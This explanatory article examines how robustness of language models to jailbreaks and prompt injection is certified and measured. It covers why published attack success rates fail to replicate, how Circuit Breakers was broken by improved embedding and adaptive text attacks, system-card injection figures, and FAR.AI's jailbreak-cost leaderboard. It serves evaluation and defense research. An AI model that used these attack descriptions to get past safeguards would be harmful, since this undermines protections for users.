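Checking more versions of a harmless prompt also makes a false alarm more likely. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, a defense that checked 21 versions would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, errors on similar versions tend to occur together, which would lower this figure. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* still reports lower accuracy on safe prompts as the number of erased tokens grows, especially with Llama 2 as the filter.

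The guarantee also requires the harmful request to remain intact in the prompt. If the attacker rewords it so that the filter no longer recognizes it, deleting tokens will not restore the original wording.

### Certificates for a distribution

Statistical certificates like those in *Lumos* cover rewording more easily. The distribution of prompts can include paraphrases, role-play and known jailbreaks, however much they differ, and the tester does not need access to the model's internals. But the certificate bounds only the average over that distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses the prompt.

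The distribution can also be much narrower, covering only a model's random answers to one fixed question. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* bounds the error rate of those answers. The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B through a commercial service, and an automatic verifier labeled the answers. The same calculation would bound the rate of harmful answers to one jailbreak prompt.

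The tester can sample whole conversations and treat each as one trial. If 299 conversations of 20 messages contain no failure, the failure rate per conversation is below 1% with 95% confidence. This test takes 5,980 model calls. The attacking program can adapt to the model's replies, provided that every conversation starts afresh and the program carries nothing over from earlier ones. The bound then applies only to that program.

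*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) builds its guarantee from bounds on single turns. The simplest method takes the lowest probability of a safe answer in any state the conversation can reach and raises it to the power of the number of turns. If that probability is 97%, the chance that all 20 answers in a 20-turn conversation are safe is guaranteed to be at least 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The paper improves this bound by grouping similar states into modes and treating turns within a mode separately from transitions between modes. If 17 turns within modes are each at least 99.9% safe and three transitions are each at least 97% safe, the guarantee rises to about 90%.

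These products do not require the turns to be independent, but each bound must hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. This is hard to establish from random conversations because they may never reach the most dangerous state. In experiments on six language models, the measured safety was higher than the certified bound. This is expected if the bound is valid, but a test against weak attackers could give the same result even if the bound was wrong.

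The methods protect against different attackers and have very different costs:

| Method | Attacker | Guarantee | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | Makes any change smaller than R to an image | The most likely label stays the same | Usually 99.9% per image | 100,000 classifier runs to certify, 100 or more per answer |
| SmoothLLM | Adds a string that fails when k characters change | Each attempt fails with a calculated probability | No sampling error, but k is an assumption | N model runs per prompt |
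| Erase-and-check | Adds up to d tokens to a request the filter recognizes | The filter still flags the request | Certain, if the filter always gives the same verdict | d + 1 filter runs for tokens at the end, far more elsewhere |
| Bound over prompts or conversations | Draws from a fixed distribution | The failure rate is below a limit | Usually 95% | 299 clean trials for a limit of 1% |
| Turn-by-turn bound | Acts within the modeled states at every turn | The whole conversation stays safe with a calculated probability | Depends on how the tester bounds each turn | Depends on the number of modes and transitions |

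A developer can combine some of these guarantees. Suppose a filter that always gives the same verdict recognizes all of 299 harmful requests drawn from a fixed distribution. With 95% confidence, it recognizes at least 99% of such requests. If the developer adds erase-and-check, the filter will also flag that 99% whichever 20 tokens an attacker adds to the end. But the 99% applies only to requests drawn at random from the distribution. An attacker who also chooses the request will look for one in the remaining 1% or write one outside the distribution.

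## Why have published numbers failed to replicate?

Most defenses come without a proof, so developers support them with measured attack success rates. When other researchers test the same defenses, they often get much higher rates. Sometimes the original number was wrong, for example because a bug had weakened the attack. In other cases the number was right for the few conditions tested, such as a set of ten, but people took it to mean that attacks in general would fail.

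### Circuit Breakers, from 4% to 100%

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced a defense designed to disrupt the answer itself. Their training compares the model's internal activations with those of the original model and minimizes

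loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(new, old)) on harmful text + c₂ × |new − old| on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model away from the states in which it previously wrote harmful text, while the second keeps its other behavior unchanged. All the weight is on the first term at the start, and the two terms count equally by the end.

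Zou and colleagues expected the training to work against attacks nobody had seen yet because it targets harmful answers instead of particular prompts. They tested it on requests from HarmBench, a standard set, with no attack and with each of nine different attacks. The average attack success rate over requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Some attacks did much better than the average. PAIR, for example, still succeeded on 23.3% of requests against the defended Mistral model.

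One of the nine attacks changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into. An attacker who has the model's weights can set these numbers directly, even to values that no typed word would produce. This attack succeeded on 80.4% of requests against the original Llama-3 model and 9.6% against the defended one. For Mistral, the figures were 92.1% and 15.7%. Because the attack worked well on the undefended models, nothing suggested that it was faulty.

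In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack with the same defended models, evaluation script and judge. They replaced the optimizer, which had been very sensitive to its step size. They also started the search from a sentence of instructions instead of a row of x's, because the models had tended to continue the row. These two changes required no extra computing and raised the success rate to 51.7% for Llama-3 and 57.2% for Mistral. They then sampled an answer after every five steps of the attack, 20 for each request, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful, which raised the success rate to 100% for both models.

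Judge errors do not explain the increase. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of the verdicts and found one false positive among 20 and three missed successes among another 20. The request with the false positive had other answers that were harmful.

The 100% figure doesn't show how much Circuit Breakers helps, because the same attack also succeeded on every request against three models without the defense. Schwinn and Geisler also consider the attack unrealistic for models that a company runs on its own servers, and recommend it mainly as a sanity check.

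They also mention outside testers who were getting past the defense with handwritten jailbreaks, which require no access to the weights. Zou and colleagues claimed only that the defense withstands unseen attacks in single-turn conversations, so these jailbreaks contradict the claim if they work with a single message, but not if they need several.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke the defense using ordinary text. Their adaptive attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, and they checked the successes by hand. The first four rows of the table are for Llama-3-8B, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

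| Test | Attack | What changed from the row above | Success rate over requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Six attacks on the prompt's text | | 0% to 7.5% |
| Zou and colleagues | Embedding attack | Direct control of the embeddings | 9.6% |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Embedding attack | Better optimizer and starting text | 51.7% |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Embedding attack | 20 answers per request | 100% |
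| Nasr and colleagues | Text written by a trained program | Text only, with an attacker that adapts | 100% |

None of these results shows that the original 3.8% was wrong as an average over its ten conditions. In a separate test, *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found that Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of an automated prompt attack from 82% to 6%, but combining that attack with a second one raised the rate to 78%. The defense does stop many ready-made attacks, but the broader claim that it would also stop attacks designed after it failed to hold up.

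### A standard re-test for image defenses

Developers of image classifiers had the same problem earlier. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels. The figure is supposed to cover every change within that limit, so if an attack within the limit lowers accuracy below the reported figure, that figure was too high.

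*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

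Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published classifiers that do not use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. In the worst case it fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, and the developers had reported 52.81% after restarting a standard attack 180 times, which took far more computing than AutoAttack. All nine results for randomized defenses were also lower than reported. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised some figures and lowered others.

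One cause of the inflated figures was numerical. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change which label wins, but it pushes the winner's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published classifier for which almost every entry in the gradient was zero, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made the test much more accurate. One of their gradient attacks avoids the problem by minimizing

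(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The classifier makes a mistake when this ratio falls below zero. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the top and bottom equally.

Another cause was reliance on a single attack. One defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein ran four attacks on it separately, the classifier still labeled 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% of images correctly. With the attacks combined, it labeled 18.5% correctly. Its accuracy without any attack was also 79.3%, so a tester who used only the third attack would have found no weakness.

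Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but later researchers found that it overstates the robustness of diffusion defenses. Language models have no such minimum test. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers have not agreed on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model, whereas for images they can fix the size of the permitted change.

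### One answer against 392

Published numbers can overstate the strength of attacks as well as defenses. In the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined, one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries per request and GCG had one. The first attack leaves the request unchanged and draws eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, such as different temperatures. A scoring model then picks the most promising answer. GCG improved a string of characters over 500 steps, and the testers drew one answer using the final string.

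With so many tries, the first attack could have scored very high even if changing the decoding settings had no effect. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search.

To test whether decoding settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as broken if any of the 49 answers succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered each answer's chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value for others. Over 49 answers, that small chance can become a large chance of at least one success.

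Another published comparison tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak scored 88% and the plain requests scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the score rose to 83%. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model, so they were less effective than repeating the plain requests.

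The remaining five-point gap is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and a judge may misclassify incoherent answers as harmful. Even so, most of the best jailbreak's apparent gain could come from the number of tries. A fair comparison with plain resampling would also use the same temperature and judge.

### Rankings that change with the judge and the budget

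In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small models, using 50 requests. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language ranked first, at 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), when any answer without a known refusal phrase counted as a success. When a Qwen model scored the answers using written rules, the same attacks ranked last, at 4 of 150 (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% correctly counted answers without a refusal phrase, but it was wrong as a measure of harmful answers.

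No judge was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave a success rate of 0% for DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a story, while the Qwen judge gave 37.3%. For the plain requests sent 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, phrase matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the Qwen judge 50%. A reader's informal check gave about 42%, close to the Qwen figure, but with only 50 requests, the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 36% to 64%.

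The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of answers allowed per request changed. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When each could draw at most five answers, the rewording attack scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches in the rewording attack from five to one, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal.

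*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks equal budgets by counting every answer drawn from the target model, including those used for preparation. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a language model to search through a tree of possible prompts. With five answers per request on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests, compared with 43.5% for a best-of-N attack. With 100 answers, the best-of-N attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's lead at five answers is too large to attribute to chance. The gap at 100 answers is only nine requests (192 successes against 183), which could be due to chance if the results were independent.

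The target model also mattered. With 100 answers on GPT-4o, TAP scored 85.0% and the best-of-N attack 54.5%. Averaged over five models, the best-of-N attack and a set of eight handwritten templates each did better than six of the seven attacks that use a language model. But all seven used small models to write their prompts, so stronger models might have changed the order.

Even figures from the same paper may not be comparable. In the main test by He and colleagues, the best-of-N attack scored 92% and 71% on two open-weight models from OpenAI. In a later test on the same models, it scored 33% and 36%, but that test used different requests, a stricter judge and 20 answers instead of 100. All four numbers may be right, but nobody can tell from the percentages alone which changes caused the drop.

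### Where the errors come from

Beyer and colleagues trace many unreliable results to small test sets. Common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them. If two teams test the same attack on separate random samples of 50 requests, and the true success rate is 30%, their results will differ by 18 percentage points or more about one time in 20 through chance alone.

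A test can also be too small to support a true claim. A paper on OpenAI's o1 claimed that the model refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than earlier models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the test counts from a chart. On a public set of 313 harmful requests, o1 handled 274 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 247, a clear difference. On 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the counts were 232 and 222, and a gap that large would arise about 12% of the time if the models were equally good. Beyer and colleagues still consider the conclusion sound, but only because the paper also used larger private tests.

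Large effects take less data to detect. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a test, the true success rate on similar requests is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. This is one reason a small re-test can be enough to refute a claim of robustness but not to establish one.

Running an experiment only once adds uncertainty, because both the attack's search and the model's answers can vary by chance. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. In a second run, the measured success of translation attacks would almost certainly still differ widely between the two judges. But under the Qwen judge, DeepInception had 56 successes and another attack had 55, so their order could easily change.

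Unreported software settings can change a result even when the attack and the model have the same names. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with six setups that a careful researcher might choose, varying the conversation format, the numerical precision, the filter for impossible inputs and whether there was a system prompt. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in the five setups with a system prompt and 47% of the time in the one without. Each setup used only 100 requests, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences, but probably not for the drop to 47%.

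In another test, an invisible error had a similar effect. Llama 2 begins each answer with a whitespace token, which disappears when software converts the answer to text. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when the attack code accounted for this token and 63% when it did not. The 63% understates what GCG can do, but anyone who reran the faulty code would probably get much the same number, so a successful replication does not prove that a measurement is right.

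Most tests also use greedy decoding, as Beyer and colleagues note, so a low attack success rate may be accurate for the test but underestimate the rate for a chatbot that samples its answers at random.

Overfitting to the test is harder to see. Many attack programs search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here". A model trained on such attacks will resist other attacks with the same aim better than attacks with a different one. For example, Zou and colleagues tested a model trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests, while PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed opening, succeeded on 59.9%.

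Circuit Breakers may have benefited from a milder form of this problem. Beyer and colleagues measured the probability that various models assigned to an opening like "Sure, here's a blog post" in reply to a harmless request about programming. The Circuit Breakers version of Llama-3 assigned it a lower probability than any of the other models, probably because its training data contained harmful answers with similar openings. An attack that tries to force this opening has to overcome the phrase's low probability as well as the model's defenses against harmful content. Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using a separate set of HarmBench requests, but that precaution does not help if the training data and the test attacks share the same openings.

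A company may also change a commercial model without changing its name. He and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which others can request for as long as OpenAI offers them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they used whatever version the service provided at the time. If a later test of those two models gives a different rate, the original number may still have been right when it was measured, because the model, its filters or its standing instructions may have changed since.

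Selective publication can produce false results even when every test is sound. Suppose 20 teams each test a different defense on 50 random requests, using an attack that succeeds 20% of the time. Even if none of the defenses works, there is a 63% chance that at least one team will see a success rate of 10% or less. If only that team publishes, its defense will appear to at least halve the attack's success rate, and a re-test will probably find no effect. Attack developers can also choose which results to report. Beyer and colleagues note that most papers report one attack budget, typically the one with the highest success rate, instead of showing how success changes with effort.

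A record of every attempt is usually needed to determine afterward which of these causes affected a number. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. The logs available to them were not detailed enough to recalculate comparable rates, so they had to run new experiments.

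## How do developers and outside testers report robustness now?

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested it. According to VentureBeat, people had known about the risk of prompt injection for years, but no one had quantified it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave attack success rates by product setting, number of attempts and safeguards.

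VentureBeat's figures from that card show that attack success varied widely by setting. In a coding environment without safeguards, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

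Anthropic has used 14 scenarios in similar tests, and the last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. If they were calculated that way, a gap this large would arise about 40% of the time even if the safeguards did nothing. For coding, where no attack succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.5% if 200 was the total number of attempts. If the attacker instead made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, as in Anthropic's later coding tests, the 95% upper bound on the share of new scenarios where an attack would succeed within 200 attempts is 7.2%.

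### Three tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows the results with extended thinking. The safeguards are probes that check incoming content for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include auto mode, which adds a filter on the agent's actions. The last column is calculated from the scenario counts and applies to new scenarios of the same kind, with the same attacker and safeguards.

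| Setting | Scenarios and attempts on each | Without safeguards | With safeguards | 95% upper bound for new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | 21% |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario | 30% |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, no scenarios | 2.3% |

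Without safeguards, attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but the weaknesses were different, which the rates over attempts alone don't show. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, and even in those scenarios less than 2% of attempts succeeded. In computer use, all 15 or so successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In the 11 browser scenarios with at least one success, about 43% of attempts succeeded.

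The tables have no confidence intervals, and their captions note that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. Anthropic does discuss chance in one case, where the computer-use rate with extended thinking off rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. In the coding results for another model, Claude Mythos 5, turning the probes on slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to help an attacker, so the rise is probably chance, which suggests how much a scenario count can vary between runs.

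Anthropic describes the threat model as deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target setup and risk being detected when they retry. The coding test was less demanding in one respect, because the attacker, Gray Swan's automated tool Shade, had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so it had not adapted to Opus 5.

Progress can be hard to track from one system card to the next when the attacker changes. In coding, no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded, while 17.44% of attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The increase is more likely due to a stronger attacker than a weaker model, but confirming this would require testing both models against the same attacker.

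### From 0.2% to 2.0% on a new benchmark

Anthropic also reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built together with several AI developers, Anthropic among them, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where an injection could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. The attack success rate against Opus 5 without added safeguards was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

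The 2.0% must be an average of estimated probabilities, not a count of broken scenarios, because 2.0% of 28 scenarios is about half a scenario. If Anthropic ran each attack once, 0.2% corresponds to two successes. If there were about 40 attacks per scenario and both successes were in the same scenario, a random 15 of its attacks would include at least one success 62% of the time. Averaging that with zero for the other 27 scenarios gives 2.2%, close to the reported figure. The 2.0% may therefore come from one weak scenario rather than a small weakness in all of them.

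On the same assumption, Opus 4.8's 0.5% corresponds to six successes. Two equally robust models would show a gap at least this large about 29% of the time, so the improvement is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is much clearer. Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt (about 35 successes) and 20.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards that would tend to favor the rivals. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's score directly because that model had been a target in the competition.

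The 0.2% supports only the claim that attacks collected from a competition rarely work on Opus 5 in these 28 scenarios. The set of attacks is static, so the result gives little information about how Opus 5 would hold up against an attacker who studies it. The result is also weak evidence about other scenarios, because even if none of the 28 had broken, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that would break would be about 10%.

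The IPI benchmark replaced an older one from Gray Swan on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Replacing a saturated test makes differences between models measurable again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. For example, any difference between the 2.0% and Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan test could reflect the change in models, the change in tests, or both.

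OpenAI made a similar change for GPT-5.2, removing the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. If a model fails on 3 of 313 requests, its failure rate is 1.0%. Removing 250 requests that every model handled safely would raise that rate to 4.8% with the same three failures. OpenAI also found that grading errors caused part of the apparent decline in one version of GPT-5.2.

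### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The browser result drew the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the attack success rate had fallen to zero across 129 test scenarios. That result is for Opus 5 with auto mode; without safeguards, attacks worked in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it.

Results for other models suggest that the low attack success rate is mostly due to auto mode. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 81 to one, with a single success in 1,290 attempts. With auto mode on, the new model and its predecessor therefore differed by one successful attack.

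Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a product that always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. The card gives browser results for no safeguards and for full auto mode, but not for the probes alone, so neither result measures the risk for someone who uses Cowork without auto mode.

The zero result puts an upper bound of 0.23% on the average success rate per attempt across the 129 listed scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, the table gives an upper bound of 2.3% for an attacker with ten attempts. Professional red-teamers, people hired to attack systems as a test, wrote the injections. Neither bound covers a red-teamer who could watch what auto mode blocks and revise the attack for weeks.

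### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI mostly publishes attack success rates per attempt. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI tested the three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, with GPT-Red, an attacking model it had trained through self-play. About 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded. Prompt injections, which OpenAI calls indirect attacks, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

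The IPI benchmark ranks the three models in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on Sol, 30.4% on Terra and 43.9% on Luna. OpenAI used its own attacker and environments and reported single attempts, so both rankings may be correct.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The second figure means 2.87% of indirect attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. Differences between scenarios would make that chance lower, but an average over attempts does not show by how much.

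OpenAI reports some jailbreak results as refusal rates. It found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own behavior, but the remaining 8.5% is not the product's attack success rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer, and OpenAI has separate classifiers that can block harmful answers.

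For Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how many scenarios remained unbroken after 150 and 320 queries, so readers can see the attacker's budget. *FrontierBreach*, from the outside company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other benchmarks recorded zero successful attacks because their attacks were limited. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark by how often its attacks succeed, so it has a reason to find strong attacks but also to count successes generously. It verifies successes with fixed programs, which leaves less room for generous counting.

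### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures robustness in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, and the leaderboard covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

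FAR.AI's testers broke known jailbreaks into 67 parts, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Testing all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

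| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be chance, but the exact prices are less certain. The averages divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also modeled an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, screens candidates on eight requests and confirms those that pass on about 100. This calculation discounts jailbreaks that share most of their parts, since ten variations on one idea are little better than one. By this measure, breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain, which is more than the $300 in FAR.AI's headline.

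The choice of measure also changes which domain looks weakest. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cybersecurity was the cheapest domain in which to attack Grok 4.5, at $24. In the single-attacker model, it is the most expensive of the four domains where the random search succeeded, at $206. The announcement also says the $58 attack works in every domain. But the full report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single domain, and the random search found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

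For the two models that withstood testing, FAR.AI uses the rule of three to give a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then at 95% confidence fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 on average to find one. The result is a bound on the average cost, although FAR.AI presents it as the least an attacker would spend. An attacker facing an average cost of $14,200 would have about a 26% chance of success within the first $4,300.

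The $14,200 figure is also a rough guide at best because FAR.AI gives the same amount for the attacker who screens candidates on eight requests and for one who runs every candidate about 100 times. By FAR.AI's own formula, the second attacker should spend up to 13 times as much on candidates that fail.

Judge errors make the test for a universal jailbreak stricter than it appears. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. The judge may do better on the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. But nobody knows its miss rate on the most robust models, because the labeled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successes.

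FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because they cost too much to run at this scale. It acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, and that doing well in this test does not certify that a model is safe.

### When does a jailbreak count?

Whether someone has "jailbroken" Claude Fable 5 depends on the definition. Franco's panel of judges confirmed some successful attacks on it, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be true because Franco counted each harmful answer, while FAR.AI required one method to work on most requests in a domain. One success may be enough for a person with a single harmful request, but someone who needs help with every step of a long project needs a method that keeps working.

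Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, depend on the same choice. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks could go unclaimed even if people get individual harmful answers every day. To interpret an unclaimed bounty, readers also need to know how many people tried and for how long. Anthropic reported results from live prompt injection bounties in earlier system cards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

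Another measure is how long experts take to break a system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every system eventually failed. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. An attack success rate of 100% would not have shown that progress. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The time needed also depends on who is attacking, so a report should describe the testers' skills and tools.

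Many findings from outside testers may never reach developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, and proposes a disclosure system like the one in cybersecurity. Until such a system is in place, a low number of reported jailbreaks is weak evidence that few exist.

### Proposals for common rules

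FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which says that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks it lists should reliably get a model to give harmful help. The standard relies on defenses that several developers already use, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Failing the standard is strong evidence of a weakness because the attack has been demonstrated, but passing shows only that a model resists this set of attacks.

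Cisco (2026) proposes that developers publish attack success rates by type of strategy with every release. It also proposes that organizations hold back a deployment if results worsen on the three most important attack procedures, and review any model whose success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between two test regimes. Breaking results down by strategy would expose weaknesses that an average hides. But a fixed 15-point threshold doesn't account for the number of attempts. With 50 independent attempts in each regime and a true rate of 30% in both, a gap of more than 15 points would arise by chance about one time in ten.

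### A complete robustness statement

None of these formats puts everything a reader needs in one place. The following statement does so for an invented email assistant called Clerk.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the attacker described here can make Clerk leak private data in fewer than 1.3% of email tasks like those tested. |
| Threat model | The attacker can send emails that Clerk reads, sees its replies and knows how its defenses work, but has no access to its weights. An attack succeeds if any private data reaches an address the user did not choose. |
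| Scenarios | 600, drawn at random from 20,000 tasks based on volunteers' mailboxes. The developers used none of them to build the defense. |
| Attempts | Up to 100 per scenario, stopping at the first success. The attacker revises the attack after each failure and carries nothing over between scenarios. |
| Result | Two of 600 scenarios broke with the injection filter on, and 71 with it off. The filter blocked 6 of 500 harmless tasks. |
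| Judge error | A program checked every attempt, and people confirmed both successes. In a separate check, the program caught 297 of 300 known leaks, including encoded and reworded ones. |
| Attacker budget | $40 per scenario, or $24,000 in total, for an automated attacker running on the strongest public model of November 1, 2026. No account bans. |
| Version | Clerk 3.1, build of November 14, 2026, at temperature 0.7, with the filter on and no fallback model. |
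| Expiry | February 28, 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools or filter change, or a stronger attacking model appears. |

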